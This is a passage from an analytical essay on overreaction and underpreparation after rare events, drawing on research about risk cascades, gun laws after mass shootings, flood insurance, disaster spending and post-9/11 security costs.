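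At $10 million per death prevented, spending $13.6 billion would have to prevent 1,360 deaths to be worth its cost, and Kuran and Sunstein reasonably ask whether governments would have saved more lives by spending the money on smoking or diet. Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti later reported, in 2011, that Superfund clean-ups reduced birth defects among babies born nearby by roughly 20 to 25%. Their finding makes "almost no benefit" hard to defend, though it doesn't show that the programme was worth its cost.

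### Apples and an airliner

Growers used Alar, the chemical behind the apple scare of 1989, to keep fruit on the tree longer. About 1% of Alar was UDMH, a carcinogen. The EPA proposed a ban in 1985 but dropped it when its scientific advisers found the evidence too weak. In January 1989, interim results from the manufacturer's study showed more tumours in rodents given high doses of UDMH, but no change in those given moderate amounts of Alar.

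The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from these results that one in every 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme 60 Minutes presented the claim in front of an apple with a skull and crossbones on it. The group had planned for many outlets to carry the message at once, so that the story would keep going by itself. Schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The manufacturer withdrew Alar that year.

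The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. A United Nations panel thought even that was too high and concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Others still defended the campaign's science in 1998, as Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote.

If the EPA was anywhere near right, the public's belief was badly wrong, but that doesn't mean Alar should have stayed on the market. The campaigners' figures imply that 20 to 26 million children had been exposed. Even at a cancer risk of one in 250,000, Alar would cause 80 to 100 cases among them, which is a lot to accept for better-looking apples. If the United Nations panel was right, it would cause none. Kuran and Sunstein doubt that the withdrawal would have passed a cost-benefit test, partly because children eat fewer apples when they are more expensive. But most of the losses they list came from the panic,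 and a quiet withdrawal would have avoided them.

The third case began in July 1996, when TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, killing all 230 people on board. By Eisensee and Strömberg's measure, news pressure the next day was the highest of the year, above that on the day of the Atlanta Olympics bombing. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile. A White House commission proposed extensive precautions against terrorism within 45 days of its creation, and President Clinton approved most of them within another month.

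No evidence of a bomb or missile had turned up by 1999. In 2000, federal investigators concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, probably because of an electrical fault. The physical evidence for this is strong, though some people still dispute it. The useful lesson was about fuel tank safety, but regulators did not require airlines to make the vapour less flammable until 2008.

Kuran and Sunstein report an estimate that the security measures cost more than $6 billion a year. To cost no more than $10 million per death prevented, the measures would have had to prevent at least 600 deaths a year, more than the toll of two crashes like Flight 800. They may also have caused some deaths by encouraging people to drive instead of fly. The attacks of 2001 showed that terrorism against airliners was a serious danger, but the crash of Flight 800 was not evidence of that danger.

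This may not have been a cascade, because, as Kuran and Sunstein point out, the same crash can frighten millions of people independently. They think officials privately doubted the terrorism theory and pretended to take it seriously, but they offer little direct evidence for this or for the hidden doubts they describe at Love Canal. They also say they chose cases that illustrate the theory well, so the cases show how a cascade could work but not how often public alarm is a cascade.

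### Why officials act

Officials may favour action even when they are not hiding doubts and hold no mistaken beliefs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein call the preference for doing something over doing nothing "action bias" and say it is especially likely when people can get credit for responding to a risk.

The council that paid $5 million a year for dam work worth $1 million had this problem. If its town has 50,000 people, the work costs each of them $100 a year, and few will vote against a councillor over that amount. Approving the work is therefore better for a councillor's career, although it is bad for the town. Carey faced a similar choice at Love Canal, where residents shouted that he was killing their children.

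People can get credit for acting from themselves as well as from voters. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some drivers went to Virginia to fill their tanks. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the extra driving almost certainly put these drivers in more danger than the sniper did, but it let them feel they were doing something.

The same incentives discourage action before an event, when few people are paying attention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, 2021). Officials who want votes therefore have more reason to spend after a disaster than before one, though Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

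Action bias has exceptions. People often blame a regulator more for approving a drug that kills than for delaying one that would have saved lives. Officials probably choose whatever will be easiest to defend later, and after a widely reported disaster that is usually visible action.

### Events as coordination points

Astral Codex Ten gives a more favourable explanation for large reactions to dramatic events. Even when an event is weak evidence, it can let people who already wanted change count on one another's support, as Scott Alexander said of the Weinstein allegations.

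Suppose 100 people in an industry know that abuse is common, and each would speak out if she expected at least 30 others to do the same. While each expects only five others to speak, they all stay silent, since it would be foolish to act alone and risk retaliation from the abusers. Then a famous case makes each of them expect 50, and all 100 speak. The case has changed what they expect other people to do without teaching them anything new about how common abuse is.

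This is closely related to the reputational cascade, because in both, people hide what they think until they see what others will say. According to Kuran and Sunstein, social pressure at Love Canal silenced people who doubted the danger. In Hollywood, people who knew about the danger had kept quiet under social pressure until the cascade let them speak.

Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can do good by overcoming apathy about long-neglected problems. Their list of likely cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights and the fall of communism in eastern Europe, along with McCarthyism.

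Alexander's argument weakens a common charge of overreaction, made when a legislature ignores a proposal for years and then passes it within weeks of a disaster, although the risk has not changed. If supporters were waiting for enough allies, the timing doesn't show that anyone misjudged the risk, or that the proposal was good. Alexander's other example of a coordinated push is the War on Terror, and he calls the reliance on dramatic moments a necessary evil. An event gives an advantage to whoever has a plan ready, whether or not the plan would have prevented the event.

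### Lay and expert judgement

So far, "overreaction" has meant doing more than the expected number of deaths would justify. The psychologist Paul Slovic rejected that standard in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In a form of the "rival rationality" argument, he accepted that people often lack information that experts have, but thought they reasonably weigh things that expert estimates usually leave out, such as the threat of catastrophe or of harm to future generations.

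Kuran and Sunstein agree that such concerns are legitimate and that setting priorities is not just a technical matter. But they reply that public discussion also shapes these concerns. Collisions with deer killed about 100 Americans in 1996, but people learn to see those deaths as sad accidents and deaths from waste dumps as an outrage. A cascade can therefore change both how likely and how unacceptable a danger seems.

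In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, Dan Kahan, Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil argued that people's beliefs about risk follow from their views of how society should be organised. Egalitarians tend to distrust industry and worry about pollution, while individualists, who value free markets, tend to dismiss such worries. Supporters of gun control fear shootings, while opponents fear being unable to defend themselves. If disputes about risk are really about values, letting experts in cost-benefit analysis settle them takes a political decision away from citizens and treats their values as mistakes.

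Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that this "cultural cognition" is itself a form of error. People adopt the beliefs of those around them, and they let their moral commitments influence how they judge facts. He thought a democratic government should respond to its citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes.

Sunstein seems right about the facts. Values can determine how much more a death from toxic waste should count than a death from hitting a deer, but not whether the canal caused miscarriages. If people believe it did because their political allies do, their belief is poor evidence. But Kahan and colleagues rightly question who decides which beliefs are mistakes. Experts have political values too, and the first official reassurances at Love Canal came from people who didn't yet have enough data to know.

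### Misleading cascades and justified mobilisation

A cascade and a justified campaign can look the same because both grow quickly, have energetic leaders and put pressure on people who disagree. The best way to tell them apart is to check where the supporters' information comes from. Many of Harvey Weinstein's accusers described what had happened to them personally, so each new account added evidence. Almost everyone who was afraid of Alar relied on the same extrapolation from rodents, so hearing the claim from more people added no evidence.

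Another sign is whether people become less worried when a good study finds much less danger than they feared. They should, even if they still want some action. At Love Canal, fear rose with each alarming study and hardly fell when scientists discredited it. That suggests a misleading cascade, though residents who had heard officials change their story several times had some reason for distrust.

Comparing the public statements of the relevant scientists or officials with their answers to an anonymous survey would also show whether the apparent consensus is real. If they are much less worried in private, the alarm probably depends on social pressure. If they are more worried in private, as Hollywood insiders were, then social pressure probably explains the earlier calm.

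None of these checks settles whether the policy is good. A campaign may exaggerate a danger and still demand something worthwhile, as the campaign against Alar may have done, and a justified campaign may choose a bad remedy. The remedy has to address the actual cause and be worth its cost at the best available estimate of the risk. The precautions that followed the Flight 800 crash did not address its cause, because baggage screening could not have prevented a fuel tank explosion.

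## What happens to laws and precautions after a rare event

Public alarm gives officials a reason to act, but it does not determine which laws they pass or how long people stay careful. Political scientists have several theories about these responses. Economists have measured them in two American cases with long records: gun laws after mass shootings and flood insurance after floods.

### Theories of sudden policy change

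In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that most policies hardly change for years and then change a lot in a short time. Legislators can follow only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to small circles of specialists, officials and interest groups. When an issue suddenly attracts wider attention, outsiders get involved and often describe it in a new way. American nuclear power, for instance, went from a symbol of progress to a symbol of danger. On this account, a burst of legislation isn't necessarily an overreaction, because problems may have built up while nobody outside the circle was paying attention.

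Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines what sets off such a burst. He uses "focusing event" to mean a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He found that an event matters more if an organised group is ready to use it. Engineers and seismologists wanted better preparation for earthquakes, but there were few such advocates for hurricane preparation.

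In a 1972 essay on the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem fades. In his "issue-attention cycle", experts know about a problem before the public does. A dramatic event then causes alarm and a confident demand for solutions. People gradually realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem, lose interest and turn to something else. But Downs noted that the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlast it.

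None of these theories includes a standard for when a response is too large. In 2012, the political scientist Moshe Maor defined policy overreaction as a policy that imposes costs on society without offsetting benefits, counting both objective and perceived costs and benefits. Because perceptions count under this definition, two people can disagree about whether a law is an overreaction without either getting a fact wrong. Counting only objective effects requires estimating what would have happened without the law, which is difficult even for speed cameras.

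### Gun bills after a mass shooting

American state legislatures considered 20,409 firearm bills between 1990 and 2014, and 3,199 of them became law. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) used these records to study how a mass shooting affects gun policy in the state where it happens. They counted shootings that killed at least four people and in which at least three victims were not relatives or partners of the killer, excluding gang violence and other crime. There were 169 such shootings between 1989 and 2014.

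Luca and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose gun bills rise from 16 to 20 in a state that has had a shooting, and from 16 to 18 in states that have not. The first state would probably have reached 18 anyway, so the researchers would attribute only the other two bills to the shooting. This works if the number of bills would have changed by the same amount in all the states without the shooting. They checked whether 32 economic, demographic and political variables predicted shootings, and only unemployment did. Higher unemployment also went with fewer gun bills, so it could not explain an increase.

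A mass shooting raised the number of bills introduced the next year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. The increase was larger after shootings that killed more people or received more television coverage. Which laws then passed depended on the party that controlled the legislature. The ranges below are calculated from the study's coefficients and standard errors.

| Outcome in the year after a shooting | Estimated change | 95% margin of error |
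|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced, all legislatures | +15% | +1% to +32% |
| Bills introduced, Republican legislatures | +49% | +16% to +93% |
| Bills introduced, Democratic legislatures | +11% | −5% to +30% |
| Laws loosening restrictions, Republican legislatures | +123% | +34% to +270% |
| Laws loosening restrictions, Democratic legislatures | −22% | −63% to +68% |
| Laws tightening restrictions, Republican legislatures | 0% | −37% to +59% |
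| Laws tightening restrictions, Democratic legislatures | +1% | −24% to +33% |

Luca and colleagues kept the 15% figure when they published the study in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* gives the journal version's other main results as 50% more bills and 120% more laws loosening gun restrictions under Republican legislatures, close to the 48% and 115% in the text of the 2019 version. But a 2016 draft put the increase in loosening laws at 75%, according to a passage quoted on Skeptics Stack Exchange (2016), so the size of the Republican response is less certain than its direction.

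The average state passed only about one loosening law every four years. If Republican states started from that rate, the doubling would add roughly one law for every three or four shootings.

The true number is probably higher, because the study could not classify every law. Two people read a summary of each law and decided whether it tightened or loosened restrictions, but they agreed on a category only 52% of the time. Luca and colleagues used only the laws whose direction both readers agreed on, 872 that tightened restrictions and 312 that loosened them.

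Shootings may still lead to stricter laws, despite the results in the table. Democratic legislatures could have passed a third more of these laws after a shooting without the study detecting the increase. After shootings that killed ten or more people, the number of stricter laws increased significantly under both parties, although that result rests on only 11 cases.

The method also misses any nationwide response. If a shooting in Connecticut prompts new laws in California and Maryland, those states are in the comparison group, so the increase looks like part of the national trend. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that 16 states and the District of Columbia passed gun-control laws in the year after the 2012 shootings in Aurora, Colorado, and at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. That may have been a national response, but 16 states is not obviously unusual, because states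 passed about 35 tightening laws in an average year even by the study's incomplete count.

### Was the response out of proportion?

Mass shootings caused about 0.13% of American gun deaths over the period, according to the 2019 paper. A later presentation, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra's *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, gives 940 deaths out of 856,897, or 0.11%. Luca and colleagues estimate that each death in a mass shooting led to as many new bills as about 125 other gun homicides.

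That ratio is very uncertain. The estimated effect of ordinary homicides was small and imprecise. The true effect could be zero, which would make the ratio infinite, or large enough to lower the ratio to about 14. Ordinary homicides are also less random than mass shootings, which makes their effect harder to isolate. Still, mass shootings clearly receive far more legislative attention per death.

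Whether this is overreaction depends on what the bills do. A ban on one type of rifle may do little about the other 99.9% of gun deaths, but a law on background checks or safe storage could reduce them. Cutting them by one in 900 would save as many lives as ending mass shootings altogether. Luca and colleagues say their results don't necessarily mean politicians are overreacting, since a shooting may break a deadlock over changes people already wanted. Scott Alexander made a similar point about the Weinstein allegations. We can't tell from the number of bills which explanation is right.

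### Legislators who vote as they did before

A shooting could lead to more legislation without changing any legislator's mind. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2026) examines whether state legislators voted differently on gun bills after a mass shooting in their own district.

They began with 15,299 bills from all 50 states, which the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control organisation, had rated as strengthening gun control, weakening it or doing neither. They combined the ratings with voting records from 2011 to 2022 to give 14,585 legislators a yearly score on gun policy. The scores come from comparing legislators in pairs. If *p* is the probability that legislator *i* supports gun control more than legislator *j*, then

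log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = λᵢ − λⱼ,

where each λ is a legislator's raw score. A gap of one point between two raw scores means a probability of about 73%. Chen and Kappelman then converted the raw scores to the scale of an existing index of legislators' general ideology, so that they could compare scores from different years. In the converted scores, which they used for all their results, lower numbers mean more support for gun control.

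The main result rests on only 90 of the 14,585 legislators, those who had one of the 53 usable shootings in their district and had voted often enough before and after it. Their scores moved by an average of 0.024 points relative to those of legislators who never had a shooting in their district. The margin of error ran from −0.105 to 0.152, which rules out an average shift of more than about a fifth of the typical spread among legislators. The result was similar for both parties, for school shootings, for the deadliest shootings and for legislators whose districts were up to 100 miles from a shooting.

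Looking at the shootings one by one, Chen and Kappelman found a statistically significant change after six of the 53. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three. Some legislators may really have changed their votes, but too few to move the average.

Chen and Kappelman's best-known example is weak evidence. John McKinney, the Republican state senator for the town where the Sandy Hook shooting happened, helped pass Connecticut's strict new gun law. His score went from 0.398 in 2011 to −0.972 in 2012 and −0.997 in 2013, a large move towards gun control. The shooting happened on 14 December 2012, so nearly all of the change came before it. Chen and Kappelman describe it as a change after the shooting, though one no larger than random variation could produce.

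Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Imagine a legislature in which 60 of the 100 members favour looser gun laws. In an ordinary year, the leaders bring one such bill to a vote, and it passes by 60 to 40. In the year after a shooting, guns are at the top of the agenda, so the leaders bring two, and both pass by the same margin. The number of laws loosening gun rules has doubled, although every member votes as before. Baumgartner and Jones's theory would predict this, since attention can change quickly while preferences stay the same.

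The results might also differ because the two studies overlap only from 2011 to 2014, and the parties were further apart on guns in the later years. Another possible reason is that Chen and Kappelman's scores mainly show how legislators compare with their colleagues, because the conversion to the ideology scale resets the zero point for each state and year. If a shooting moved every member of a legislature by the same amount, most of that movement would not appear in the scores.

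### Why looser laws can follow

After a mass shooting, the most prominent demand is usually for stricter gun laws, but Republican legislatures respond by loosening restrictions. Many of the proposals for stricter laws are popular. Chen and Kappelman cite a 2022 Gallup poll in which 92% of adults and 90% of Republicans favoured background checks for all gun sales.

The legislators see this as a response to the shooting, and often argue that armed citizens can stop a killer. Florida's Republican legislature both tightened and loosened gun laws in response to the 2018 shooting that killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. Within weeks, it raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts order the temporary removal of guns from dangerous people. In 2019, it allowed trained teachers to carry guns in class.

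Organisation also matters, as Birkland's work would suggest. Luca and colleagues cite evidence that supporters of gun rights were more likely than their opponents to write letters and give money, and that gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. A few constituents who vote only on gun rights can influence a legislator more than many who mildly prefer background checks. Luca and colleagues found no sign that the response was larger in states with more gun owners, so local support for guns does not seem to be the whole explanation.

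Mass shootings may also change public opinion less than the news coverage implies. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions* (Frey and Kirk, 2021) used surveys from 1987 to 2018 and found that support for stricter gun permits rose after mass shootings only among Democrats, except that school shootings increased support in both parties. A Republican legislator may therefore face a loud national demand that few of his own voters share.

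*Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) estimates that a mass shooting lowers the Republican share of the vote by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happens, which is too little to threaten anyone in a safe seat. In close races for the US House of Representatives, political donations can cancel out this loss. *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2026) found that political groups on both sides of the gun debate give more to candidates after school shootings, and that in competitive districts the combined increase has no measurable effect on the result.

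Parties can also pressure their members. One Republican legislator in California, whom Chen and Kappelman interviewed after a shooting in the member's district, claimed that party leaders had said each tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending the seat. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat, but they verified that the legislator tweeted nothing about gun policy for the next 181 days.

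The balance of organisation between gun-control and gun-rights groups may have changed since 2014. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Everytown for Gun Safety, founded after Sandy Hook, spent more than $15 million on state elections in 2020. It also cites a Giffords count of 42 laws tightening gun control and 14 loosening it that year. But that three-to-one ratio is close to the previous period's 872 to 312, so these figures alone don't show that the gun-control movement has become more successful.

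Private responses to shootings can also conflict with public demand for stricter gun laws. *Friends and Firearms*, a 2026 working paper, reports that mass shootings increase demand for guns in distant places with social ties to the area of the shooting. The increase was larger in counties with more Democratic voters, so some people may want to own a gun while also supporting stricter laws.

### Flood insurance after a flood

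Flood insurance is a good test of how long private caution lasts, because the price hardly changes after a flood. Standard American home insurance excludes flood damage, so homeowners need a separate policy that they must renew every year. The federal government bases premiums on flood-risk maps and does not raise them for a house that has just flooded. A rise in the number of policies after a flood therefore reflects higher demand, probably because people think another flood is more likely.

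In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) followed flood insurance in communities across the United States through the large regional floods of 1990 to 2007. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood and was 9% above its earlier level the year after. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. The same rise and decline followed if a community flooded again.

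These percentages are relative to a small number of insured households. If 30 households in 100 had insurance before the flood, about 33 would have it at the peak. Even when public concern was highest, most people who lacked insurance did not buy it.

Gallagher considers the rise itself striking, since flood maps and decades of records were already available and one more flood added little to them. The decline is better evidence that people forget. The median county had three of these floods in 18 years, so a 50-year record would contain about eight. By the gamma rule, one extra flood should raise the estimated risk by about an eighth, compared with a similar county that escaped it. Nine years later, both counties would probably have had one or two more floods, but the extra one should still raise the estimate by about a tenth. A homeowner who used the whole record would have lost only a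 small part of her added concern by then, but the observed effect had disappeared.

Gallagher simulated the full-record method with floods since 1958 and could not reproduce the pattern either. A model in which homeowners gave recent floods more weight than old ones fitted better. Homeowners may do this because they forget old floods or judge the risk by what comes easily to mind. Newcomers may count only the floods since they arrived.

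The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, which would fit with newcomers ignoring earlier floods. But counties with more people moving in did not react more strongly to a flood. Gallagher had only community totals, so he could not tell whether people cancelled their policies because they had forgotten the flood or because they had sold the house. He did find reasons to reject the explanation that new flood defences had made insurance unnecessary. For example, most large flood-control projects dated from before 1980.

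People seem to learn better from evidence that arrives close together. In an article for general readers, Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods with a cluster of cancer cases that appeared within three years. Residents' response to the cancer cases matched the standard model of learning. But floods are spread over decades, and homeowners took little account of past ones, even though official maps summarised the risk.

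Insurance take-up also rose in communities that did not flood but shared a television market with one that did. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities, and take-up stayed higher for six years. Within a television market, neither distance from the flood nor similarity of flood history made a difference, although people can learn more about their own risk from a flood in a similar place. Some of these homeowners may have bought insurance they did not need.

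That would be an overreaction in belief, but it happened in a country with too little flood insurance. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have none. The temporary rise probably brought many owners closer to the right amount of cover. However, most premiums were 30 to 40% above the expected damage, so insurance was worth buying only for people who particularly wanted to avoid a large loss.

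### What voters reward

Public spending on protection, such as flood defences and emergency training, also depends on what people notice. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that voters reward relief but not preparedness. They compared how American counties voted in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with how much federal disaster money the counties had received, and allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

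Federal spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, while natural disasters caused $16.5 billion in damage a year. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness in the three years before the 1988 election and 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election.

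Disasters helped cause this shift. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics focused on the government's failure to help victims. The agency became better at relief, and prevention received less attention. One rare event can also draw money away from preparing for others. After the September 11 attacks, the government gave large grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Excluding those grants, preparedness spending fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to 53 cents before the 2004 election, the year before Hurricane Katrina.

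Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of damage. They compared later damage in counties that had received more or less of this spending, and found that a 1% increase in spending was associated with about 0.13% less damage. That is a large return because damage was about 85 times the spending.

Regression to the mean could have inflated this estimate. Preparedness money tends to go to counties that have just had a disaster, and their damage would probably have fallen anyway. Healy and Malhotra therefore adjusted for earlier damage, which made the effect somewhat smaller but still statistically significant. Their figure is an average over a period when spending was low, so we can't use it to predict what a much larger programme would achieve. Even so, the return could be far below $15 and still justify spending more.

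Voters may ignore preparedness because they can't see its results. A family that receives a cheque after a flood knows what it got and who sent it. But if a levee keeps the family's house dry, they can't know that the house would otherwise have flooded, and the president who paid for the levee may have left office. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that people prefer payments to themselves over projects they share with everyone else. These are possible explanations, and the voting data can't distinguish between them.

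Voters who don't reward preparedness at the polls may be unaware of it rather than opposed to it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research in which opposition to such spending came from lack of information or mistaken ideas about its advantages over relief, not from inexperience with disasters. A flood can therefore persuade people to buy insurance without increasing their support for public defences. If that research is right, explaining what the defences would save should raise public support more than another flood would.

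### Too much afterwards and too little before

The same people can both overreact to rare events and fail to prepare for them. Suppose a town floods about once in 50 years, and the danger justifies spending $1 million a year on protection. After a flood, the council spends $3 million a year for three years. Then attention fades, and it spends $200,000 a year for the next 47 years.

In the three years after the flood, the council spends three times what the danger justifies. Over the whole 50 years, though, it spends $18.4 million, when the danger justified $50 million. Cutting the budget after the flood without raising it in the quiet years would leave the town even less protected. Spending a steady $1 million a year would correct both the excess after the flood and the shortfall in the quiet years.

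A homeowner's flood insurance ends unless she renews it, while a law normally stays in force until the legislature repeals it. Luca and colleagues cite research that attributes California's assault weapons ban to a 1989 schoolyard shooting in Stockton. That law had no expiry date. Congress passed a federal ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and it lapsed in 2004.

Insurers could likewise make private precautions last longer by selling flood policies that run for several years or renew automatically. Gallagher thinks this would probably benefit homeowners, because people who bought cover just after a flood would keep it after they stopped thinking about floods. It would be a worse deal for those who bought it only because they had seen television coverage of a flood elsewhere.

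## Policy changes after terrorist attacks, nuclear accidents and a pandemic

Floods and mass shootings happen often enough for economists to compare hundreds of places. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and COVID-19 each happened once, so researchers can only judge the responses case by case. The same four questions apply to each: what the event showed about future danger, what governments changed, what harms and benefits followed from the change, and whether governments later reversed it.

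### The attacks of 11 September 2001

Judged by the record of earlier terrorism alone, the September 11 attacks should have raised the estimated rate of attacks on that scale by about a third. But officials had other evidence in autumn 2001. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) reports that American intelligence agencies thought as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives might be in the country. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later said that any security expert at the time would have predicted dozens more such attacks.

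If those fears had been right, heavy emergency spending would have made sense, because an attacker who is still at large is one of Alexander's exceptions. By 2005, however, the FBI and other agencies had not found a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the United States. That should have lowered the estimate of the threat, but federal spending on homeland security stayed high, at $75 billion in 2009 compared with $20.1 billion in 2001.

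Within ten weeks of the September 11 attacks, Congress set up a new agency to screen air passengers, and a year later it created the Department of Homeland Security. Mueller and Stewart put the total increase in domestic security costs over the decade at more than $1 trillion, excluding the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In their search of the department's documents, they found only one numerical estimate of how much the added security reduced the risk.

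The department often chose what to protect by scoring each possible target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the damage an attack would do, and out of 20 for how likely an attack was, then adding the two scores. A building that nobody would attack could score 80 out of 100 and outrank a smaller one that terrorists were certain to hit. If the department had multiplied the scores, the first building would have scored zero. Adding them led officials to neglect probability even if they felt no fear.

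### What the security spending had to prevent

Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the new measures. Mueller and Stewart got round this by asking how many there would need to have been for the spending to pay for itself:

attacks per year needed = yearly cost of the measures / (loss per attack × reduction in risk)

They put the yearly cost at $75 billion, counting increases in federal, state and local spending and in domestic intelligence. They assumed that the security already in place in 2001 and a more watchful public would cut the risk by 50%, and the new spending by another 45 percentage points.

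| Kind of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks per year needed |
|---|---|---|
| Car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | $100 million | 1,667 |
| Bombings like those in London in 2005 | $5 billion | 33 |
| Attacks like those of September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.83 (one every 14 months) |
| Nuclear bomb in Manhattan | $5 trillion | 0.033 (one every 30 years) |

Mueller and Stewart describe the 1,667 attacks a year as the number the new spending would have to stop, but this is too high. They assume that half would fail anyway and 5% would succeed despite all security measures, so the new spending would have to stop 750 a year, which is still two a day. If the only danger were attacks on the scale of 2001, the spending would have to stop one every 32 months, but Clauset and Woodard's estimates imply only one such attack worldwide every 93 to 343 years.

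A fairer test would count attacks of every size, since the same measures protect against all of them. Suppose the old security would have let through one London-sized attack a year, one like the 2001 attack every 50 years and one nuclear bomb every 1,000 years. The expected losses would be $5 billion, $4 billion and $5 billion a year respectively, or $14 billion in total. On Mueller and Stewart's assumption that the new measures stop 90% of the attacks the old ones miss, they would be worth $12.6 billion a year, about a sixth of what they cost.

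Someone who thinks nuclear terrorism is much more likely could reach the opposite conclusion. If the old security would have let through one nuclear attack every 60 years, preventing those attacks would be enough to justify the new spending. Mueller and Stewart reply, I think convincingly, that such a person should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism specifically, rather than spend tens of billions of dollars on general protection.

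The analysis covers security measures as a whole, and individual measures may do better or worse. Mueller and Stewart think hardened cockpit doors may well be worth their cost, but not air marshals. They also doubt that full-body scanners are worth $1.2 billion a year.

### Whether the measures worked

Later attacks may have been few because the measures worked, but a quiet decade is only weak evidence of that. Mueller and Stewart therefore examine the plots that the authorities exposed. Risk analysts often treat an annual death rate of one in 100,000 as the limit of acceptable risk, and terrorism would have to kill more than 3,000 Americans a year to reach it. Mueller and Stewart argue that the toll would have been far lower even if every exposed plot had succeeded. They also quote Michael Sheehan, a former head of counter-terrorism for the New York police, who thought the most important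 work since 2001 had relied on capacity that already existed. But the exposed plots don't include any attacks that security deterred people from planning, and nobody can count those.

The best evidence on deterrence comes from the early 1970s, when American airports installed metal detectors after a wave of hijackings. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that new attempts became less likely once passengers had to go through checkpoints. However, attackers seem to have adapted. Enders and Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but some other kinds of attack increased.

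CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises a review of five such studies. Tighter airport security was associated with about six fewer hijackings in each period studied and about seven more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and assassinations. The review found no significant change in the total number of hijackings and other attacks combined.

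This substitution weakens the case for guarding one kind of target, but it also makes past attack rates a poor guide to what would happen if a government removed the guards. Mueller and Stewart are sceptical of stories about cunning terrorists, such as the claim by a former deputy head of Homeland Security that terrorists turned to shoe bombs because airlines had hardened their cockpit doors. They point out that few airlines had fitted the doors when the shoe bomber tried his attack in late 2001, and that a cockpit door is no defence against a bomb.

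All the studies in the review used data from before 2001. Public Safety Canada, the Canadian government's security department, noted in a summary that there was almost no high-quality evaluation of counter-terrorism measures. This lack of evaluation is itself a serious failing for a programme that costs $75 billion a year.

### Deaths on the road

After the September 11 attacks, some people drove because they no longer wanted to fly, which led to more road deaths. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, compared fatal crashes in the 12 months from October 2001 with the average for the same months in 1996 to 2000. He added nine crashes a month to that average because 2001 had been slightly above it before the attacks. He found 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, which he converted to 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked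 planes.

Other researchers used different baselines and got larger numbers. For October to December 2001, Gigerenzer's method gives about 340 extra deaths. A second team assumed that the year-on-year change in road deaths for the first eight months of 2001 would have continued for the rest of the year, and got 1,018. A third team allowed for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and got 327 a month, or about 980 for the three months. This team put the eventual toll at up to 2,300 deaths, the figure that appears in Mueller and Stewart's *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*.

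It is less clear how many of these people died because they avoided flying. Air travel fell most in October 2001, when passenger mileage was 20% lower than a year earlier, and had partly recovered by December. Driving on rural interstate highways increased most in the last three months of 2001. But the excess Gigerenzer calculated averaged 106 fatal crashes a month in those three months and 132 a month over the following nine. If people switching from planes to cars were the main cause, we would expect the excess to shrink after the first three months, so something else probably contributed.

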